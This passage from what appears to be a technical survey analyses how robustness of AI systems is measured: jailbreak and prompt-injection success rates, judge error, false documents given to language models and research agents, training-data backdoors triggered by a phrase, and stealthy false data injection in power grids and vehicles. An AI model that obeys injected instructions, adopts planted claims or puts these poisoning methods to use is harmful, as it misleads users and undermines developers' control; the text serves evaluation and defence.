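This suggests comparing any attack that makes many attempts with a simple baseline of sending the original request the same number of times. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, the ASR was 83%. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most were below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of these methods' apparent success could come from repetition.

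The choice of requests matters because some "harmful" test sets contain harmless questions. The earlier study used 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of AI companies. One was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works, which a model can safely explain. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Answering a harmless question is not a safety failure, so the ASR on such requests is a poor measure of safety.

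### Correcting for judge error

Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For a single attempt per request, the expected ASR is

reported ASR = t · a + f · (1 − a)

Suppose the true ASR is 2%, and the judge detects 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes. The reported ASR is 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and almost three quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. If the true rate were 90%, the reported ASR with the same judge would be 81.5%, so judge error can also make a model look safer than it is.

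A tester who knows t and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

a = (reported ASR − f) / (t − f) = (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

The correction is unreliable when real successes are rare. If the tester believes that f is 4%, the corrected rate is 3.1%, but at 6% it falls to 0.8%. To measure f to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, people must check about 1,800 failed attacks. Sampling error adds uncertainty even if t and f are known exactly. With 1,000 attacked requests, a reported ASR of 6.7% is then compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 3.8%.

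Retrying makes a judge's false alarms much more damaging. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have a reported ASR@100 of 99.4%. Even a 0.1% chance per attempt gives 9.5%. But a judge's errors on similar answers tend to coincide, so no simple formula corrects ASR@N. Instead, people can check the flagged answers to each request until they confirm one success. This removes the false alarms but does not recover successes that the judge missed.

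Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. They differ because the judge misses more successes on one model and raises more false alarms on the other. Testers should therefore measure t and f separately for each model and each attack method.

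### Published prompt-injection rates

Developers report some of these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A common test is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or a false document. VentureBeat summarised the figures in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Setting | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
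|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% |
| Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 0% | 0% |

The 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts shows that the test scenarios differed greatly in difficulty. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, attacks would have succeeded in practically all scenarios within 200 attempts. A Beta distribution fitted to both figures has an α of about 0.29 and would predict 87% after 1,000 attempts. This extrapolation is rough, because fitting α and β uses both figures and leaves no data to check whether the distribution fits.

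Anthropic's later models appear more resistant. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the lowest result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The card for the smaller Sonnet 5 reports an improvement over Sonnet 4.6.

For coding tasks, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) quotes success rates for adaptive attacks of 0.41% on Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% on Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied doesn't specify in its summary whether 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. ASR@200 could be as high as 56% if it is the share of attempts, but is 0.41% if it is the share of scenarios.

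## How is robustness to falsified data measured?

Testers measure robustness to falsified data against the share of sources that are false, because an intruder usually has access to only some of them. The intruder might control one sensor out of ten, or one web page among the many that a language model reads. A radius is of little use here because a forged input need not be close to the true one. An intruder who controls a thermometer, for example, can report any temperature.

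### The breakdown point

The breakdown point measures how much bad data an estimate can tolerate. It is the smallest share of the data that someone has to replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. According to Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, Hampel introduced the measure in 1968, and Donoho and Huber developed a simpler version for finite samples in the early 1980s.

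Suppose ten thermometers in a room all read 20 degrees, and an intruder changes one reading to 120. The mean rises to (9 × 20 + 120)/10 = 30, while the median, the middle value, stays at 20. Changing the false reading to 1,020 raises the mean to 120 and doesn't affect the median. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of readings that the intruder must falsify to move the estimate as far as they like. The mean's breakdown point is 10%, because one false reading is enough. The median stays at 20 with four false readings, but with five it lies halfway between a true reading and a false one, so its breakdown point is 50%.

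Some authors instead define the breakdown point as the largest share of falsified readings that the estimate can withstand. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses this definition, which gives a breakdown point of 40% for the median of ten readings and zero for the mean.

The median can also move a long way without breaking down. If the true readings are 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25 degrees, the median is 20, and an intruder who replaces the four lowest with 120 raises it to 24.5. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines a measure for such cases as the smallest share of false data that can shift the estimate by a stated amount. If a shift of 3 degrees matters, the threshold breakdown point here is 30%, because three false readings out of ten are enough to raise the median to 23.5.

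In machine learning, it is better to define failure as crossing a stated threshold than as an unlimited shift, because a classifier's output can only switch between labels. The tester looks for the share of false sources that can cause such a failure.

### Designing an injection test

In an injection test, the tester deliberately feeds false data into the system:

1. Choose which sources an intruder could control, and falsify a growing share of them, such as 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%. Each larger set should contain the smaller ones, so that only the share changes.
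2. Choose how to falsify them. Common options are to replay old data, add a constant offset or invent new values.
3. Run the system on the same situations with and without the false data. Record failures and, if the system has a detector for false data, its alarms.
4. Plot the failure rate and the detection rate against the share.

Some kinds of falsification are harder to notice than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses several kinds in messages between vehicles. Some senders repeat one false position, some add a fixed offset to their true position, and some report a new random position every time. Others send correct values too late, which a plausibility check on the values won't catch.

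Which sources are falsified matters as much as how many. Ten sensors form 45 possible pairs. If falsifying only one of those pairs can cause a failure, a test that picks a pair at random will fail 2.2% of the time, but an intruder who can choose freely will pick that pair. As with noise, random selection is therefore enough only for testing robustness to accidental faults.

The tester should also count undetected failures. Suppose that 120 of 200 trials fail and the detector raises an alarm in 90 of those 120. The failure rate is 60% and the detector catches 75% of failures, but the most useful figure is the 15% of trials (30 out of 200) that fail without an alarm. When none of the data is falsified, every alarm is false, so the alarm rate at that point on the curve is the false-alarm rate.

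### False data injection in power grids

Control centres estimate the state of a power grid from meter readings. They then compute what each meter should read in that state and raise an alarm if the differences are too large:

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Here z is the list of readings, x̂ the estimated state, H a matrix that converts a state into expected readings, and τ the alarm threshold. The check works well for faulty meters, because their errors usually contradict other readings. If lines carrying 60 and 40 megawatts feed a line carrying 100, a faulty reading of 80 on the first line would make the two incoming flows total 120 instead of 100.

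Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the check can't detect false readings that agree with each other. If the three meters above read 80, 40 and 120, the sum is correct again. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses (the points where lines meet), an intruder in most cases needed to falsify only 10 of the 1,122 meters (less than 1%) to give one chosen quantity a false value. However, Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model of the grid and assumed that the intruder knew the grid's configuration, information that is hard to obtain.

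Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. They simulated the same 300-bus grid with a year of hourly demand and sensors at 87 buses. They falsified 9, 26, 52 or all 87 sensors, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. The intruder knew only the past and present readings of the sensors under their control. Islam and colleagues tested eight attacks, including a new one of their own, against ten machine learning detectors trained on examples of all eight. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 5% of clean validation data, which is fairly lenient because it means more than one false alarm a day with hourly readings.

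The table shows how often the new attack went undetected. The figure of 77% follows from the published average over the four shares.

| Falsified sensors | Missed by the learned detectors (average) | Missed by the standard check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (10%) | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| 26 (30%) | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| 52 (60%) | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| 87 (100%) | 78.3% | about 77% |

The miss rate hardly depends on the share of false sensors, so honest sensors gave little protection against this attack. They gave much more against one of the older attacks, which the standard check caught every time when some sensors were honest but missed 95.8% of the time when all 87 were false. Testing that older attack at only one share would have been misleading.

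The results also depend on how well the detector suits the attack. Another older attack evaded one network 90.0% of the time, but only 11.8% of the time when the network also received information on whether the readings were physically consistent. The best of these physics-based detectors missed 10.8% of falsified data over all eight attacks, but 73.8% for the new attack. A detection rate measured on known attacks therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on a new one, and the same is true of defences against adversarial examples.

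To measure the damage, Islam and colleagues added up the sizes of the errors in estimated demand at all buses and divided the sum by total demand. If total demand is 100 megawatts and the control centre overestimates one town's demand by 10 megawatts and underestimates another's by 10, the result is 20%, although the estimated total is correct. The new attack caused an average error of 22.3%.

They combined damage and stealth by multiplying the average damage by the miss rate, which gave 18.7% for the new attack and 5.6% for the strongest older one. This product can be misleading because it can be above zero even when the detector catches all the damage. For example, if an attack causes 40% damage in half of the hours and none in the rest, and the detector misses only the hours without damage, the average damage is 20% and the miss rate is 50%. The score is then 10%, although no damage goes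 undetected. Averaging the damage over all hours, with detected hours counted as zero, would avoid the problem.

### Spoofed sensors and false messages in vehicles

Many self-driving vehicles use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to work out where they are. In a real-world trial, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) inserted false points into the output of a lidar on a mobile test rig and compared the estimated path with the path from a run without the attack. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three localisation algorithms. With a single lidar, no others can outvote it, so the share of false lidar data can't be used to grade the attack. The trial measured errors in estimated position, which a complete vehicle with other sensors might have noticed or reacted to safely.

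*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to trace how false data affects the movement of vehicles. The simulated vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading to each other. Of 1,870 vehicles, 374 (20%) send false messages, and 150 of the honest ones can brake or change speed in response. The simulation includes 76 kinds of falsification in nine groups, such as false speeds, replayed messages and "ghost" vehicles that don't exist. Gaber and colleagues ran an hour of traffic eleven times: once without false messages, once for each group and once with all groups combined. They kept the routes, senders and random seeds the same so that they could compare the collisions in each run with those in the clean run.

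All nine groups led to speed commands based on false messages. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then truthfully broadcast its new movement, and another vehicle reacted to that broadcast. A detector that examined only the broadcast would have found nothing wrong. A test that stops at the first receiver can therefore miss part of the harm.

The design has limits as a measure of robustness. The share of false senders is always 20%, so the results don't show how outcomes change with that share or at what share collisions begin. Gaber and colleagues also switched off the simulator's safe-following check while a vehicle was obeying a message, although a real car's own sensors might prevent some of the collisions. Of the 76 kinds of falsification, 37 concern heading, turning rate or vehicle size and only three concern replayed or outdated data, so an average over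 all kinds would depend heavily on how the list was drawn up.

### False documents given to language models

A language model's sources are the documents it reads before answering, such as search results. A false document contains an untrue claim but no hidden instructions, unlike a prompt injection. The usual measure of robustness is the adoption rate, the share of answers that repeat the false claim.

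A test of whether false documents override a model's knowledge has to include only questions that the model answers correctly without them. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without documents. When given false documents, it adopts the false claim on 450 of those 600 questions and on 380 of the other 400. The adoption rate is 83% across all 1,000 questions but 75% on the 600 it had answered correctly.

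*MisleadQA* (2026) tests each of six models only on the questions that model answered correctly without a passage. Given a false passage, the models chose the false answer on 75.4% of these questions. A true passage that didn't apply to the question misled them 29.3% of the time on average. The rate was 72.8% for OLMo-2-13B and averaged 20.6% for the other five models.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports a lower figure for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1. When all the retrieved text was false, both models abandoned correct answers in about 56% to 57% of cases. The similar rates suggest that the stronger model's greater knowledge gave it little protection.

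*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that three small models resisted a misleading passage in only 4.3% of 2,350 answers. They repeated the planted claim in 59.6% and gave another wrong answer in 36.2%. The models may not have known many of the answers from memory, since the comparison figure of 53% to 73% correct comes from tests in which they were given the correct passage. The misleading passage therefore didn't necessarily override correct knowledge in every wrong answer.

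In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 100 research tasks to test whether research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a report, notice when a source is wrong. For each task, they chose a false conclusion, had a language model write documents supporting it, and added some of these to the search results of two open-source agents, each running on three different models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

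No report did so without false documents, but 54.7% did with one, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Each search returned ten results by default, so a single false document was probably a small minority of what the agent read. A median would easily have withstood that share, but the agents don't take a vote among their sources. Even a vote might not have helped, because some of the conclusions concerned studies or events that never happened, and genuine sources seldom mention such things, let alone deny them.

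Plausibility and timing had larger effects than adding documents beyond the first.

| What varied | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Authority of the institution | high 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
| Time of exposure | before research 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before the final write-up 85.5% |

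The adoption rate of Google's Gemini Deep Research doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, and fell to 8% when the documents came from low-authority institutions. A test with only one document, or only documents from low-authority institutions, would have made the system look much more robust.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all classified as misleading when asked to check them, so the agents adopted claims that a dedicated check can catch. Telling one of the agents to verify its evidence and having a second agent check the report together reduced adoption from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model. The model at 62% did slightly better with either defence alone, possibly because the checking agent searched the same contaminated results.

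### Falsified training data

False documents can also reach a model through its training data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false claims, which the models then repeated in 95.8% to 100% of direct answers. But in a game where the right move depended on the same facts, the models made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The measured effect of falsified training data therefore depends heavily on whether the tester asks for the fact or observes a decision based on it.

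Attackers can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, the measure researchers had previously used to describe such attacks. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish.

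With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. It is unknown whether 250 documents would suffice for much larger models or for behaviour more complicated than gibberish.

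Clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. A similar effect appeared in a small image classifier trained on mislabelled digits with a white patch in one corner. Adding 9,000 clean digits to its training data raised its error rate on other digits with the patch from 9.8% to 60.5%.

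Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task with the name, so training can attribute the German to the task and ignore the name. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N the number of clean ones, and q their similarity to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the German to the task and to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and P = 5,000, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the agreement with the experiment is not independent evidence. The formula also fails to explain why one model learned the backdoor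 from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

The language experiments only fine-tuned two small models, so the effect may differ in larger models or in training from scratch. Still, developers who check a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone may find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor when they add the batch to the rest of their data.

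## How do results on single inputs add up to a statement about the whole domain?

No useful classifier can be robust at every possible input, because some inputs always lie next to a boundary between labels. But those inputs may be blends of two signs that no camera would record. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that real images with different labels are much further apart than the radii used in robustness tests. A model could therefore be robust at every real photograph, but nobody can check them all. Proofs over whole domains don't scale well either. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best method existing at the time could handle at most several thousand neurons.

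Another way to avoid the problem is to certify answers one at a time. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes networks with a built-in check that certifies an answer only if no small perturbation could change it. Answers for inputs near a decision boundary get no certificate. The statistical measures below instead allow for some failures and estimate how common they are.

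### Means, shares, pairs and losses

The simplest measure is the mean of the local probabilistic robustness PR(x, ε), which estimates G(ε). With n test inputs,

mean robustness = [PR(x₁, ε) + … + PR(xₙ, ε)] / n

An alternative is to set a minimum level, such as 99%, and count the inputs that reach it:

share above the level = (number of inputs with PR(x, ε) ≥ 99%) / n

These two measures can rank models differently. The table shows invented results for two models on five road signs.

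| Model | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Sign 3 | Sign 4 | Sign 5 | Mean | Share at 99% or more | Share at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0% | 100% |

Model B has the better mean and the larger share of signs at the 95% level, but model A has the larger share at the 99% level. If the signs are equally common, the mean shows how often a car will misread one. The share is more useful when every input has to meet a minimum standard. A manufacturer that requires 99% reliability at each junction could use A at four of the five signs and B at none.

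Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use pairs of inputs instead. They draw x and x′ independently from the inputs that occur in use, consider only pairs at most ε apart, and require

P( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − τ

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the labels, k limits how fast these probabilities may change, and τ is the tolerated share of violations. With k = 2, the outputs for two images at a distance of 0.05 may differ by at most 0.1. This limit allows boundaries between labels, because the probabilities can shift gradually from "20" to "70".

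Two randomly drawn photographs are almost never that close together, so Mangal and colleagues propose computing a region certain to contain every violating pair, then using importance sampling within it. They had not yet tested the algorithm on a network. The definition also ignores the true labels, so a model that gives every input the same answer satisfies it.

The statistically robust risk, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their work on noise training, does use the true label y:

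risk = the expected value of loss(x + δ, y), with x and y drawn from the inputs in use and δ from the perturbation distribution

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one, the risk is the overall failure rate under noise. Other losses can weight errors by seriousness, for example by counting a missed pedestrian 100 times as much as a false alarm. The risk is then no longer a probability, and a few confident errors can dominate it.

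### The robustness margin

All these measures need a radius, which is often hard to choose. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, choose the tolerated share of failing images instead and calculate the radius. For each correctly classified image, they use a formal verifier to search for the critical radius, the largest at which no perturbation changes the label. For a tolerated share q, the robustness margin is the radius R at which

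P( critical radius of x < R ) = q

With q = 5%, the network is adversarially robust at radius R on 95% of the images it classifies correctly. The margin R is a distance in the input space, not a difference between class scores. It doesn't show how small the critical radii are among the least robust 5%.

Kielhöfer and colleagues compare two ways of computing a 95% confidence interval for R. The non-parametric estimator makes no assumption about how the critical radii are distributed. It sorts the radii and uses the binomial distribution to select the two that form the ends of the interval. With 200 images and q = 5%, these are the 5th and 17th smallest radii.

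The parametric estimator assumes that the logarithms of the critical radii follow a normal distribution, so it can use the mean and standard deviation of all the logarithms, not just the few smallest radii. On three networks for handwritten digits, it needed about 100 images to reliably identify which of two networks had the larger margin, while the non-parametric estimator needed at least 200. The smaller sample saves considerable computation, because finding each critical radius takes several runs of a verifier.

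The non-parametric interval is unreliable for small samples. With 20 images, it extends from the smallest critical radius to the fourth smallest, but there is a 36% chance that all 20 radii are above the true margin. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true margin only about 63% of the time. At least 72 images are needed to reduce the chance that all the radii are above the true margin to the intended 2.5%.

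The parametric estimator's accuracy depends on its assumption. In the earlier thesis *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Kielhöfer (2024) concluded that this assumption was too strong. A Bayesian estimator that relied on it used about 30 images and agreed with the reference value only about 80% of the time. The later paper calls the parametric estimator accurate because its intervals, pooled over 1,000 repetitions, covered the reference value. But a pooled range can cover the reference value even if many of the individual intervals miss it.

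Kielhöfer and colleagues also recommend adding images until the intervals of two networks no longer overlap. But even if the networks are equally robust, their intervals will eventually separate by chance, which is the same problem as repeatedly checking a failure rate without a correction.

### More images or more noise?

To estimate a mean over the domain, a tester first samples images and then samples perturbations of each image. Suppose the tester uses 500 images with 1,000 perturbations each. If the model fails half the time on 5% of all images in the domain and never fails on the rest, the true failure rate is 2.5%.

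If the 500,000 trials were independent, the standard error would be √(0.025 × 0.975 / 500,000), or 0.022 percentage points. But the sample contains only about 25 vulnerable images, and it could easily contain 20 or 30. Each one raises the estimate by 0.1 points. With n images and k perturbations per image, the correct formula is

SE = √( B/n + W/(n·k) )

B is the variance of the failure rate between images, here 0.05 × 0.5² − 0.025² = 0.0119. W is the average variance of a single trial on a given image, here 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125. The standard error is therefore 0.49 percentage points, 22 times the value from the first calculation. The 95% interval is about 1.5% to 3.5%, compared with 2.46% to 2.54% in the first calculation.

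| Images | Perturbations per image | Runs of the model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 500 million | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 500,000 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 500,000 | 0.05 |

Beyond about ten perturbations per image, only adding images makes the estimate more precise. With a large data set, one perturbation per image is often enough, as in noise training. A tester can estimate the standard error without knowing B and W by computing each image's observed failure rate, then dividing the standard deviation of the 500 rates by √500.

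Estimating the share of images whose robustness reaches a set level takes many perturbations per image. PRBench, a benchmark of noise and adversarial training, used 100. With 100 perturbations, an image counts as reaching the 99% level if the model fails on at most one of them, so an image with a true robustness of 98.5% is wrongly counted 56% of the time. Adding more images doesn't remove this error, because it affects every image whose robustness is close to the level.

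### gRoMA

RoMA estimates robustness near one image by fitting a normal distribution to the model's scores on noisy copies. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend it to whole classes:

1. Draw images of one class at random.
2. Run RoMA on each image that the network classifies correctly.
3. Average the results to get a score for the class.
4. Use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

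They tested a network with about 800,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, using 100 images per class and a noise radius of 0.04. Testing each class took less than 21 minutes. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane score doesn't represent the whole class, because they concentrated on photographs of one aircraft type, the Airbus A320-200.

The error bound is much weaker than it looks. For values that lie within a range of width w, Hoeffding's bound becomes

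P( error ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/w²)

A probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so w should be 1. With 100 images and a tolerance of 5 points, the right-hand side is then 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Levy and colleagues instead set w to span five standard deviations on either side of the mean, assuming a normal distribution. They reported a chance of less than 0.16% that the error for ships exceeds 5 points, and less than 0.0005% for several other classes.

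The assumption fails if most images are very robust and a few are not. Suppose 6% of the images in a class always fail. A sample of 100 images has a 0.2% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate is 6 points too high. That chance alone is 400 times the stated 0.0005%. With w = 1, a tolerance of 5 points at 95% confidence requires 738 images per class. That tolerance is still far larger than the 0.39-point gap between the best and worst classes, so the bound can't confirm which class is more robust.

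Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using gRoMA to certify high-risk systems. They write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples are needed to certify a failure probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence. With w = 1, the inequality requires more than two billion billion images.

They also acknowledge that RoMA's formal guarantee does not hold when the scores are not normally distributed. One of their remedies is to narrow the set of perturbations until the scores pass the normality test, and to mark the excluded perturbations as uncertified. The certificate may then leave out the conditions in which the model behaves most erratically.

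### Weighting by operational profile

Levy and Perl weight the class scores by an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. If w(i) is the share of inputs of kind i and p(i) is the failure rate on them,

overall failure rate = w(1) · p(1) + w(2) · p(2) + …

In this invented example, the same sign reader has very different failure rates in two places.

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of driving in Arizona | Share of driving in Norway |
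|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.1% | 95% | 60% |
| Rain | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| Snow | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.2% | 2.1% |

An unweighted average of the three conditions would be 4.0%, which is wrong for both places.

Zhao and colleagues apply this idea to much smaller parts of the domain, dividing it into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label. They estimate each cell's weight from recorded inputs by kernel density estimation, which centers a small probability distribution on each recorded input and averages these distributions. They then draw random inputs within each cell, count the misclassifications, and combine the results with the formula above.

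In one demonstration, a square was divided into 62,500 cells and a network was trained to classify points in it. Weighting raised the average failure rate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because many of the points in use lay near the boundary between the classes. On handwritten digits, weighting reduced the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference (23.8% without weights and 23.4% with them).

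The network in the square misclassified 1.80% of its test points. If those points follow the profile, this figure directly estimates the same failure rate, and it is almost four times the weighted result. A likely cause is that Zhao and colleagues label cells without recorded points by a majority vote of the network's predictions, so a cell in which the network is always wrong counts as perfectly reliable. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

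Cells are also impractical for images. Splitting the range of each of the 12,288 values in a small colour photograph in two gives 2¹²²⁸⁸ cells. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) presents a fuller version of the method, which tests a random sample of small regions around images and takes a weighted average. This version assumes that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of regions, which agrees with the two-stage calculation above.

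However, its variance formula divides by the number of sampled regions as if they all had equal weight. If 10 of 1,000 regions carry half the weight, the sample gives about as much information as 40 equally weighted regions, and the true standard error is roughly five times the calculated one. A tester can avoid this by drawing regions in proportion to their weights and taking a plain average.

The profile can also guide the search for failures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) that testers waste much of their effort on adversarial examples that hardly ever occur in use, and propose looking for relatively likely ones instead. This makes sense for accidental disturbances, but an attacker can choose an input because it is rare.

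### When the profile is wrong

Test collections often contain equal numbers of each class, so they are a poor guide to the profile. Inputs recorded in use are better, and they don't need labels. But the profile can change. If the manufacturer in the example measures the profile in Arizona and then sells the car in Norway, the failure rate will be more than ten times the estimate.

The possible error is limited by how much the profile is off and how much the failure rates differ:

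error ≤ (share of inputs assigned to the wrong condition) × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate)

Moving from Arizona to Norway shifts 35% of the driving to other conditions, and failure rates differ by up to 9.9 points between conditions, so the error is at most 3.5 points. The actual error is 1.9 points. If the tester has kept the results for each condition, they can correct the profile and recompute the weighted sum without running the model again.

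Conditions missing from the test are a bigger problem. If 1% of driving takes place in fog and nobody has tested the model in fog, the overall failure rate could be almost one percentage point higher than estimated, which is five times the estimate for Arizona. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most common cells, which might cover 99% of use, and assuming the model always fails in the rest. This is safe, but the resulting upper bound on the failure rate can never be below 1%.

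### Inputs that the model misclassifies without noise

Aggregate scores also depend on how testers treat inputs that the model gets wrong even without noise. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and noisy copies of those 900 keep the right label 98% of the time. Noisy copies of the other 100 keep the same wrong label 80% of the time and get the right one 10% of the time.

| Rule | Score |
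|---|---|
| Leave out the 100 misclassified images | 98.0% |
| Count every unchanged answer as a success | 96.2% |
| Count only the true label as a success | 89.2% |

Zhang and colleagues leave misclassified images out in PRBench because a consistently wrong model isn't robust. This justifies not counting unchanged wrong answers as successes, but not leaving the images out. One of the works they cite in support assigns a misclassified input a robustness of 0, which would count it as a failure.

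Whether misclassified images count as failures can reverse a comparison of training methods. At a radius of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, PRBench puts adversarial training slightly ahead of training with uniform noise. Wang and colleagues counted misclassified images as failures at about the same radius and found noise training ahead, by 92.4% to 88.1%. They used a different network, but the main reason for the reversal is probably that adversarial training has lower clean accuracy.

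To estimate how often a model will fail in use, testers should count every input and compare the model's answer with the true label. To measure the effect of noise alone, they can reasonably leave out inputs that the model misclassifies without noise, as long as they also report its noise-free accuracy. A comparison of two models should then use only the inputs that both classify correctly without noise, because otherwise the weaker model benefits from having its hardest inputs removed.

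## How does robustness change when hyper-parameters vary?

Every estimate so far has described one trained model, which is one draw from the many that developers could have trained on the same data. Developers choose the network's depth, the number of epochs (passes through the training data), the batch size (how many images the network processes between adjustments), the numerical precision and any noise added in training. The random seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. The developers' choices and the seed can all change the failure rate.

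A manufacturer who installs one network only needs to test that network, but a researcher who claims that a training method improves robustness has to show the improvement in more than one network trained with that method.

### Variation between seeds

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits with identical settings and different seeds. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy, then gave a formal verifier five minutes per image to prove robustness on 100 images. At a radius of 0.007 in the maximum norm, the verifier succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement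 was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval.

The spread between seeds is less extreme when expressed as a radius. The average proved share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. This implies that the seeds differ by only about 15% in the radius they can withstand, but this small difference produces a large difference in the score at a fixed radius. Some of the variation may also reflect how easy the networks are to verify.

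*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) supports this milder reading. It measured the length of adversarial perturbations for digit classifiers trained with five different random seeds. Changing the seed affected this length less than changing the image did.

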